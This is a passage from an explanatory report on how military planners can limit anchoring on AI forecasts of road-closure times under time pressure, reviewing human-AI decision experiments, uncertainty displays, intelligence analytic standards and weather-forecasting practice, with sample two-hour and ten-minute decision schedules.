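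It is less clear how much of the improvement came from weaker anchoring. Nobody in this experiment judged the students without the AI, and people may make fewer mistakes in 25 seconds than in 10 even without an anchor. Participants could also answer only pass or fail, so those who doubted the AI had to either accept or reject its answer, whereas an officer who doubts a forecast of 36 hours can say 45.

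### Giving the time to the doubtful forecasts

A staff can't give every forecast all the time it deserves, so Rastogi and colleagues worked out a rule for dividing a fixed amount. The rule sorts cases by the AI's own confidence. Each high-confidence case gets the shortest time allowed, and the low-confidence cases share what remains. Suppose the staff has 60 minutes for 12 forecasts, four of them low-confidence, and wants to spend at least 2 minutes on each. The eight high-confidence forecasts take 16 minutes, and each doubtful one gets

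(60 − 8 × 2) / 4 = 11 minutes

This division is the best possible only if extra time doesn't make people's answers worse on low-confidence cases and doesn't make them better on high-confidence cases, where people might use it to reject good advice. Both assumptions are more plausible if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Rastogi and colleagues recommend a minimum time above zero in case it isn't.

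They then tested the rule with 479 people. The AI used seven facts about each student, and participants saw three more, so they could sometimes correct it. The table gives the percentage of right answers overall and for students about whom the AI was both unsure and wrong.

| Group | Seconds per student | All students | AI unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9 | 61.8 |
| AI, equal time | 17.5 | 61.5 | 36.4 |
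| AI, time varied at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1 | 36.2 |
| AI, time set by the rule | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.0 | 37.5 |
| AI, time set by the rule, confidence shown | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.9 | 43.8 |

The rule by itself had almost no effect. When participants also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high, they caught significantly more of the mistakes it made with low confidence, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. No group saw the confidence label without the rule, so the label alone may explain the whole improvement.

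Time alone didn't stop people from anchoring on the AI's answer either. When the AI was wrong and unsure, the group without AI was right 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for the group under the unexplained rule, though both had 25 seconds. The unexplained rule may also have reduced trust in the AI. Participants under it agreed with 84 percent of the AI's confident predictions, compared with about 88 percent in the groups with equal or random times. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that having long pauses only on the AI's weakest cases made it look worse than it was.

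A confidence label takes about a second to read. For a forecast in hours, the nearest equivalent is a note on whether the range includes the decision threshold. A range of 20 to 52 hours includes the 45 hours at which the detour becomes worthwhile, so planners should concentrate on that forecast. They could accept a range of 10 to 30 hours after a quick check. The experiment did not test this adaptation of the rule, which works only if the staff has already corrected the ranges against past closures.

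### Experts with ten seconds to estimate

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for emergency medicine, points out that three recent experiments on AI advice under time pressure, including Rastogi's, used no experts in the task. Rosbach and colleagues' experiment did use experts, pathologists who gave numerical estimates. They put more weight on the AI's tumour percentage with a 10-second countdown. Their average weight of advice, on a version of the measure that always lies between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

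The countdown also made the pathologists' unaided estimates about 13 percent less accurate. When people's own estimates get less accurate and the AI's don't, they should rely more on the AI. If 0.48 was the best weight to give the AI without the countdown, the best weight with it would be 0.54 under the variance formula, which is the weight the pathologists gave. The exact match is a coincidence, and the calculation assumes unbiased, independent errors, but it shows that people can rely more on an AI under time pressure without becoming more biased. Hurried estimates also vary more from one occasion to the next, which would raise the measured weight somewhat even if the pathologists ignored the AI.

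The pathologists abandoned correct answers as often with the countdown as without it. In each condition, they followed the AI from the right side of the 25 percent threshold to the wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates. These mistakes may have been larger under the countdown. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, gives an average error in these cases of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 21 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

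Rosbach and colleagues add that real deadlines in pathology come from the number of samples waiting rather than from a time limit on each one. A staff with a dozen damaged routes faces the same kind of deadline and can decide which forecasts to rush.

### Does estimating first still pay?

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared advice-first and estimate-first procedures with and without time pressure. Participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens. On-screen rules linked symptoms to medicines, and each puzzle had one best medicine, worth 1 point, and one inferior medicine, worth half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, the inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong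 recommendations that people copied.

To create time pressure, the researchers showed one timer for the whole shift and another for each puzzle, with a suggested limit of 60 seconds. Participants could exceed this limit, but the puzzle timer then turned red and counted the extra time.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without timers. With timers, the advice-first group took 39 seconds per puzzle, scored 0.72 on average and had an overreliance of 0.56. The estimate-first group took 56 seconds, scored 0.75 and had an overreliance of 0.42. The difference in time was clearly significant, but Swaroop and colleagues report no significant difference between the two groups in accuracy or overreliance. Nor did the timers significantly raise overreliance in the advice-first group. However, people who had worked with timers kept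 up their pace after the timers were removed, which made the comparison between timed and untimed shifts less clear.

The second experiment avoided this problem. Its 316 participants each worked a single 20-minute shift, either with timers throughout or without them.

| Procedure | Timers | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| No AI | Yes | 44 | 0.51 | – |
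| Advice first | No | 76 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Advice first | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Estimate first | No | 79 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Estimate first | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Time pressure significantly increased overreliance in the group that saw the AI's advice first. Under time pressure, this group was significantly faster and copied significantly more poor recommendations than the group that estimated first, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with AI. Without timers, the two procedures took about the same time.

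The extra time matters more when other work is waiting. At these average speeds, a 20-minute shift with timers would produce about 22 points from 29 puzzles with the advice first, and about 17 points from 22 puzzles with the estimate first. A staff with a queue of damaged routes to assess might face a similar loss, while a staff with only one route would lose 14 seconds.

### Why less overreliance didn't mean more accuracy

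Overreliance was possible only on the 40 percent of puzzles where the AI's recommendation was poor. With timers, the estimate-first group copied 15 percentage points fewer of these recommendations, or 6 percent of all puzzles. If they had chosen the best medicine each time instead, their average score would have risen by 0.045, because replacing a wrong recommendation gains a full point and replacing an inferior one gains half a point. Some of them presumably swapped one poor answer for another. They could also have lost the whole gain by choosing a wrong medicine in 7.5 percent of the cases where the AI recommended the best one. The measured difference in average score was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero in groups of this size.

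Results from logic puzzles could overstate or understate how much estimating first helps with forecasts. Participants had everything they needed on the screen and could check the AI's explanation against the rules. Planners can't check a forecast this way, so they may be less able to catch a bad one even when they try. But a planner may know things that are not on any screen, such as where the spare bridging equipment is. Swaroop and colleagues also suggest that unfamiliar puzzles may make everyone think carefully, in which case estimating first would add less.

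When the answer is a number, a planner can also move only halfway toward a bad forecast. Her error is then smaller than if she had adopted the forecast, but a measure that counts only copied answers would miss both the error and the fact that she limited it. The puzzles are therefore better evidence of how long each procedure takes than of how many hours off a hurried planner's estimate would be.

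Some participants seemed to need slowing down more than others. In the second experiment, people who copied many poor recommendations in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. An exploratory analysis looked at participants who saw a random mix of procedures under time pressure. Among them, estimating first raised the accuracy of these overreliers on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 percent. On easy puzzles, the overreliers were faster and about as accurate when they saw the advice first. The other half of the participants generally did as well with the advice first.

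This suggests keeping the estimate-first procedure for hard cases and for people who tend to follow the machine. However, the subgroups were small, and 20 minutes of puzzles is limited evidence of a lasting tendency. A person's susceptibility to anchors is also hard to measure reliably, so a staff shouldn't label an officer an overrelier after a few forecasts.

### Which step should the staff shorten?

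A deadline can shorten either step of an estimate-first procedure, the first estimate or the revision. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, limited the time for each step separately in tasks that involved spatial reasoning and counting. The effect of a shorter first step depended on the task. Participants with more time for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion, so short revisions left people closer to their own answers, as the adjustment account predicts.

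In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, then saw an AI's opinion and could revise their answers. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. In one condition, a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus only if it came within 30 seconds. Participants in this condition rushed more than they had to, taking about 20 seconds on average, and were slightly less accurate.

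When the AI also gave a written explanation, people under the time limit corrected significantly fewer of their own mistakes after right advice and kept significantly fewer of their own right answers after wrong advice. Haduong and Smith conclude that stress made people rely more on the AI. But greater reliance alone would have led people to correct more of their mistakes, so the results fit better with people becoming worse at telling right advice from wrong.

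In another condition, participants stood to lose 80 cents for each wrong answer. They spent 40 percent longer on their first judgment and 10 percent longer on the revision, but their accuracy changed little. Unaided people do barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so these participants had little knowledge to use in the extra time. A newly arrived officer assessing a damaged bridge has similarly little knowledge to use.

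A staff short of time could replace the revision with a fixed rule for combining the two figures, which takes seconds. Whether the first estimate is still worth making depends on how biased the machine is. Suppose haste raises the officer's typical error from 20 hours to 30, while the machine's stays at 10. If she revises her figure herself and gives the forecast a weight of only 0.3, her final error is 21.2 hours. The staff's usual rule, with a weight of 0.8, reduces this to 10.0, no better than copying the machine. Even the ideal weight, now 0.9, would only reduce it to 9.5. But if the machine's forecasts run 24 hours too low, the usual rule gives an error of 21.6 hours, compared with 26 for copying the machine. The hurried estimate therefore takes little time and gives some protection against a bias that the staff doesn't know about.

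Haste can also make a machine's forecasts less accurate. If its first forecast relies on an incomplete damage report and has a typical error of 20 hours, the best weight falls to about 0.7. The staff should therefore keep separate records of the machine's early and later forecasts.

### Who spends the time?

How much a minute of extra work burdens a staff depends on when it is done and how many people do it. Designing a display in peacetime takes hours but doesn't hold up a convoy. A prompt that takes six planners one minute each uses six minutes of work but may delay the decision by only one.

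| Measure | Work before the emergency | Time at each decision | Did the earlier experiments vary the time allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range or distribution display | Designers build it and planners practise reading it | Usually seconds for each reader | No, they compared formats |
| Competing estimates | The staff checks the models' past errors | Each reader compares and combines the figures | No, they compared kinds and amounts of advice |
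| Estimate-first procedure | The staff sets up a log and a rule | Everyone estimates while the forecast waits | Yes |
| Consider-the-opposite prompt | Someone writes the form | Each planner thinks of reasons and writes them down | No, they compared instructions |

The designer does most of the work of a display, but only if readers already know the format. Mulder's students spent a noticeable part of their time on the key when a fan chart was new to them, so a staff would want its planners to have seen one before an attack. Animated outcomes take time to watch, which makes them a poor choice under a deadline, while a quantile dot plot needs only a quick count. How well hurried readers use either is uncertain, since a format that works for someone with time to study it might lead a rushed reader to look only at the middle.

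Several models can run at once, so producing competing estimates need not delay the forecast, but people then need time to reconcile them. Lu and colleagues found that an automatic second opinion made people slower without making them significantly more accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants about mental load in a questionnaire after all 50 predictions, but the answers can't show how a panel would perform against a deadline. The staff can do most of the reconciling in advance by choosing a rule, such as taking the median, and deciding how large a gap between estimates should make someone stop and check.

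If all the planners must estimate before seeing the forecast, everyone waits for the slowest. If each of six planners has a 90 percent chance of finishing within two minutes, independently of the others, the chance that all six finish is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. Releasing the forecast at a fixed time solves this, and the log records who has answered by then. The procedure may add no delay if the model takes a few minutes to run, because planners can write down their figures while they wait. If the forecast arrives with the damage report, one officer who knows the route could estimate without seeing the forecast while the others start work.

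A consider-the-opposite prompt takes time because each planner has to think of something that isn't obvious, and that kind of thinking is probably the first to get worse in a rush. Printing likely objections on the form beforehand would be faster, but in the successful experiments people produced the reasons themselves. With ten minutes left, asking one engineer for one checkable fact makes more sense than asking everyone for two reasons.

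Preparation can save more time than a quick recommendation. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes pilots who handled simulated emergencies with different kinds of AI support. Pilots who received only a recommendation were no faster than those whose support had run continuously during the flight. They tended to be slightly slower in two of the three scenarios, though not significantly. Pilots with continuous support already had a plan when the emergency began, and the system confirmed it. Those who received only a recommendation had to check it first, which took considerable time.

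Planners could similarly prepare by estimating, when they have time, how long each main bridge would take to repair after light or heavy damage. When a report arrives, they would already have figures that were not influenced by the machine's forecast. An old estimate can also become an anchor, for instance if the bridging equipment has since moved, so planners should record the date of each figure and the facts behind it.

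## How would the measures fit into a military staff's work?

Each section of a US Army headquarters, such as logistics or intelligence, already keeps prepared figures in its running estimate, a regularly updated record of what it knows and expects in its field. Any measure against anchoring has to fit around these records and the short time a staff has for planning. It also has to deal with anchors that don't come from a machine, such as a commander's remark.

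### Where the number enters

The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022), a guide for junior US Army officers, advises anyone facing a blank running estimate to start with what they think they know. That includes the tasks, the facts, and the forces available and their condition. Officers find much of this in orders from higher headquarters and in the common operating picture, the shared display of the current situation. Staff then use the running estimate in mission analysis to work out what the problem is. According to the U.S. Army's *Modification of the planning process for sustainers part 2*, logistics planners also use it to judge possible courses of action. A closure time entered once in the logistics estimate could therefore influence both the analysis of the problem and the choice between the route and the detour.

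If the forecasting model's 36-hour figure goes straight into the shared display, planners will see the anchor before they have made their own estimates, too late for an estimate-first procedure. The staff would have to keep the forecast in a separate file until the planners had recorded their own figures. The running estimate should also state whether a figure came from the model, an engineer or last month's plan.

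Other anchors appear at the start of planning. When a US Army headquarters receives a mission, its staff collects the higher headquarters' order, maps and any existing estimates, and the commander soon gives initial guidance. If the order includes an assumption that the route will reopen within two days, planners see that figure before they read about the damaged bridge on the route. Nobody can withhold the order from the people who must carry it out, but the engineer who estimates the repair time needs only the damage report and a list of equipment, so she could record her estimate before reading the rest.

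The Army's usual rule is that a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to the units below it. If a convoy leaves in two hours, the staff has at most 40 minutes. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Planning Effectively* also recommends anticipating decisions to speed up operations, but advises planners to weigh acting sooner against preparing better. Some officers want shorter procedures. *The Three Step Estimate* describes a method for making simple plans quickly, adapted from the one that British and Commonwealth infantry battalions used in the 1940s. A short method leaves fewer places to add a safeguard against anchoring, so the safeguard has to be part of a step the staff would take anyway.

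### Military experiments on displaying uncertainty

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments by researchers at the US Army's research laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas. They recruited members of the public online and gave them civilian tasks. In the first experiment, 445 people each judged 40 cases, such as whether a student would pass or fail. One group had no help, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a display of its uncertainty. The AI was right in 76 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the task, and participants learned the correct answer after each case.

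People were much more accurate with the prediction than without it. The uncertainty display raised accuracy a little further, but this gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Response times did not differ significantly between the groups, which is encouraging for a busy staff, although nobody was working to a deadline.

A second experiment, with 600 people, compared a needle on a gauge with a dot plot, and a single probability with a distribution. Neither choice made a significant difference to accuracy or response time. Few participants did better than the AI alone. In the first experiment, 7 of 148 did so with the uncertainty display and 2 of 150 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Marusich and colleagues point out that people and AI had the same information, whereas an engineer who had inspected the bridge would have information the AI lacked.

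The uncertainty estimates were also better than a staff could expect. The researchers knew the right answers and used them to check that the estimates were good before showing them to anyone, so their result applies only to a well-calibrated display. They warn that their method isn't meant for real use.

Studies with military tasks have mostly dealt with identifying objects. *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014) is set in air defence, where expert operators have a few minutes to identify an object from uncertain sensor data. *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, by Bisantz, Cao and colleagues, used a missile-defence game in which players decided whether to destroy moving objects. The game showed doubt about an object's identity by making its symbol more transparent or adding a number. *Visualizing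 Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, by Gardony, Whitig and Okano, used virtual reality to study displays for soldiers' headsets. Such systems would label something as a threat or not and add an estimate of the algorithm's uncertainty.

The results of such studies vary with the task. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, cite earlier experiments in which uncertainty displays helped people locate a submarine and identify radar contacts. In *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, neither displayed uncertainty nor time pressure affected how accurately people chose helicopter landing sites in mountains. A review by DST Group, the Australian defence department's research organisation, found that static displays generally supported decisions better than animated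 ones. In one target-identification task, adding written confidence levels to a symbol that already showed uncertainty worsened performance, perhaps because people had too much to read.

These tasks require choosing an object's identity or a place on a map, and none measured how far a displayed number shifted someone's own estimate. For the route, their results support a simple static chart with little text, but provide almost no evidence on whether it would reduce anchoring.

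### What intelligence standards require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets rules for how US intelligence agencies express uncertainty in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203. It covers intelligence analysis, so it wouldn't normally apply to a logistics officer's closure estimate, but a military staff could borrow several of its rules.

Analysts must express likelihood in fixed terms. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent, "unlikely" 20 to 45 percent and "likely" 55 to 80 percent. The model gives an 18 percent chance of a closure longer than 45 hours, so analysts would call such a closure "very unlikely". If the staff corrected the model's range and the chance rose to 26 percent, they would call it "unlikely".

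The terms are too broad for some decisions. If the detour is worth taking whenever the chance exceeds 20 percent, "unlikely to last more than 45 hours" means that the convoy should take it, though many commanders would understand the opposite. If the break-even chance were 30 percent, the word alone could not tell the commander whether to take the detour, since "unlikely" covers both 22 and 40 percent. The staff should therefore give the percentage as well. According to an article from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976.

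ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, which is how well founded the judgment is. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An engineer could write, "The closure is unlikely to last more than 45 hours. We have low confidence in this judgment because nobody has inspected the far bank." The National Intelligence University found that analysts and agencies used confidence levels inconsistently after 2007 because that year's directive had not defined them. The current version lists what confidence can be based on but doesn't define the levels either.

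Other ODNI rules resemble the measures against anchoring. Analysts have to use practical methods that reveal and reduce bias, watch for the influence of existing judgments, and assess plausible alternatives. They should also tell readers when two agencies' judgments differ significantly, which amounts to showing competing estimates. ODNI doesn't prescribe a method for resisting the influence of an existing number, but keeping a log of first estimates would be one.

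### Why weather forecasters can leave the model until late

Severe-storm forecasters often study the weather themselves before they turn to the newest guidance. FOX Weather's *Secrets of the SPC* follows Elizabeth Leitman of the Storm Prediction Center, the US government office that forecasts severe storms. She analyses surface fronts, looks at dozens of weather-balloon soundings and finally consults a machine-learning model.

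Weather forecasting courses teach a similar approach. Lackmann, in *A General Approach to Weather Forecasting*, puts observations of past and current weather before model output. *The use of Convection-Allowing Models for Severe Weather Forecasting*, a University of Oklahoma lecture, warns that high-resolution models look realistic enough to tempt people to trust them fully. It advises students to know the state of the atmosphere from observations, to avoid picking out one or two striking outputs, and not to use such a model as the foundation of their forecast. It also cautions that machine-learning guidance can look much like a human forecast and still differ from it a great deal.

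Forecasters at the Storm Prediction Center draw weather maps by hand many times a day. The Center, quoted in another University of Oklahoma lecture, explains that drawing makes them take the time to understand the current situation. Unlike a strict estimate-first procedure, this doesn't require them to log a forecast before opening the model. Drawing gives them something to compare the model with, but leaves no record of how far the model shifted their judgment.

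Several conditions make this order practical. Weather balloons go up twice a day and radar runs continuously, so forecasters always have observations to study besides the model. They usually have time to study them, too. Moore, in *Mesoscale Analysis And Forecasting*, gives lead times of one to eight days for outlooks, one to four hours for watches and 30 to 60 minutes for warnings. Forecasters also find out within hours or days whether a forecast was right, and they come to know each model's faults. The Oklahoma lecture lists some of these, such as one model's tendency to place the boundary between dry and moist air too far east.

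A headquarters shares only some of these conditions. Its running estimates resemble the forecasters' maps, and it often knows which routes matter before anyone damages them. But a single damage report may be its only observation, closures are much rarer than storms, and the enemy may lie about the bridge, so the staff would learn its model's tendencies slowly. *Lessons Learned from the Development and Implementation of AI Forecast Guidance* (Harrison, Jirak and Marsh, 2026) draws on the Storm Prediction Center's experience of putting such guidance into service, but few headquarters will have a comparable record for road repairs.

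A class exercise suggests how a staff could follow the forecasters' order at shorter notice. In the University of Oklahoma's *Blast from the Past!*, students have 20 minutes to analyse the morning's data and draw an outlook, 5 minutes for each hourly analysis, and 10 minutes to update the outlook. The update takes half as long because they already understand the situation. A staff with ten minutes could likewise update an existing estimate but would struggle to produce a new one.

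### A two-hour decision

The two schedules below are untested illustrations. In the first, a convoy leaves in two hours and needs a decision on whether to take the detour. Under the one-third rule, the staff has 40 minutes.

| Minutes | What the staff does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Warns the convoy about a possible detour, sends three planners the damage report and runs the models out of their sight | Estimate-first procedure |
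| 5–12 | Each planner writes down a best estimate and a range | Estimate-first procedure |
| 12–15 | The log officer records the figures and releases two models' forecasts, with a dot plot and a line at 45 hours | Distribution display, competing estimates |
| 15–25 | Planners investigate any large gap and write one reason for a shorter closure and one for a longer closure | Consider-the-opposite prompt |
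| 25–30 | The log officer combines the figures by rule and notes any override | Estimate-first procedure |
| 30–40 | The staff briefs the commander, who decides | – |

Suppose the planners write 50, 60 and 70 hours, an average of 60, while the main model forecasts 36. A second model forecasts 40 but relies on the same damage report, so the staff leaves its forecast out of the calculation. The 24-hour gap exceeds the 20-hour threshold for a second look. Under the earlier assumptions (errors of 20 hours for each planner and 10 for the main model, with a correlation of 0.6 between planners), gaps over 20 hours would occur in about three closures in ten even if nothing was wrong, so the check has to be quick. The engineer telephones the bridge and finds the report accurate.

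The best weight on the machine is now about 0.75, which gives a combined estimate of

0.75 × 36 + 0.25 × 60 = 42 hours

with a typical error of 8.6 hours. The chance of a closure longer than 45 hours is about 36 percent, compared with 18 percent by the model alone. Since the detour is worthwhile above 20 percent, the convoy should take it. The planners' figures changed the decision despite their low weight. If the planners had seen the 36 first and written 40, 42 and 44, the same rule would have produced 37.5 hours and a chance of about 19 percent, and the convoy would have stayed on the route. The rule would then have counted the machine's forecast twice, once in its own right and once through the planners.

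### A ten-minute decision

In the second schedule, the convoy is already moving and will reach the turn-off in ten minutes. A third of that is 3 minutes and 20 seconds, but the staff could reasonably take five minutes if the detour is already in the convoy's orders, because the convoy's commander would then need only a short radio message.

1. In the first minute, an officer tells the convoy to expect a decision, and one engineer who knows the route reads the report and writes down a figure.
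2. In the second, the log officer opens the machine's forecast.
3. In the third, the engineer answers one question: has anyone actually seen the damage?
4. In the fourth, the log officer reads the decision from a card, and the commander confirms or rejects it.
5. In the fifth, the convoy gets its order, with five minutes to spare for a bad radio link.

The staff would have made the card in advance. The best weighting for a hurried engineer puts 0.9 on the machine's estimate. With that weighting, the chance of a closure longer than 45 hours passes 20 percent when the combined estimate passes 37 hours. The card expresses this threshold as a limit for the engineer's figure.

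| Machine's forecast | Take the detour if the engineer's figure is above |
|---|---|
| 30 hours | 100 hours |
| 33 hours | 73 hours |
| 36 hours | 46 hours |
| 39 hours | 19 hours |

If the machine forecasts 36 hours and the engineer writes 60, the combined estimate is 38.4 hours and the chance of exceeding 45 is about 24 percent, so the convoy takes the detour. That chance is close to the break-even point, where the two choices are equally good on average, so five more minutes of analysis would gain little. If the machine forecasts 30 hours and the engineer writes 100, one estimate probably reflects information that the other does not, and the staff should ask what it is before relying on the card.

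The staff has no time to use three planners, write down reasons on both sides or compare models. A second model can help only if the staff has already built it into the forecast and the card. The staff must also prepare everything else beforehand, including the record of errors, the corrected ranges, a chart that everyone can read and a detour in the convoy's orders. If no engineer is available, the staff can use the forecast alone. With 36 hours and an 18 percent chance, the convoy would then stay on the route.

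### When the commander wants one number

Commanders often want one figure, and the staff should be ready to give it. ICD 203 requires a clear main message at the start, and analysts may not avoid a difficult judgment to reduce the risk of being wrong. But the right figure depends on its use. For a timetable, the natural choice is the middle estimate, which was 42 hours in the two-hour example. For supplies, it depends on the costs of having too little and too much. If each hour of shortage costs S and each hour of surplus costs E, the best figure is the one that the closure has a chance of

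S / (S + E)

of not exceeding. If a shortage is four times as costly as a surplus, the chance is 4/5, or 80 percent, and the figure is about 49 hours. If it is nine times as costly, the chance is 90 percent and the figure is about 53. For the choice of route, the commander doesn't need a figure in hours at all. "Take the detour, because there is a 36 percent chance that the road will stay closed too long" answers the question directly.

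The demand is harder to handle when it comes early. If the commander asks after three minutes, the only figure is the machine's 36, and if someone says it aloud, the planners who are still writing will hear it. An officer could ask the commander to wait nine minutes. If that isn't possible, she can give the commander the forecast privately, say that it comes from the machine alone, and let the planners finish. Some commanders will dislike knowing a number that their staff doesn't, and others will repeat it at once. The staff should agree with the commander on how to handle this before an emergency.

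A unit that receives "42 hours" in an order from headquarters will probably copy the figure into its own running estimate, where the next planner may take it for a fact. The order should therefore also state when the staff made the estimate, what they based it on, and whether it is a middle estimate or already includes a margin.
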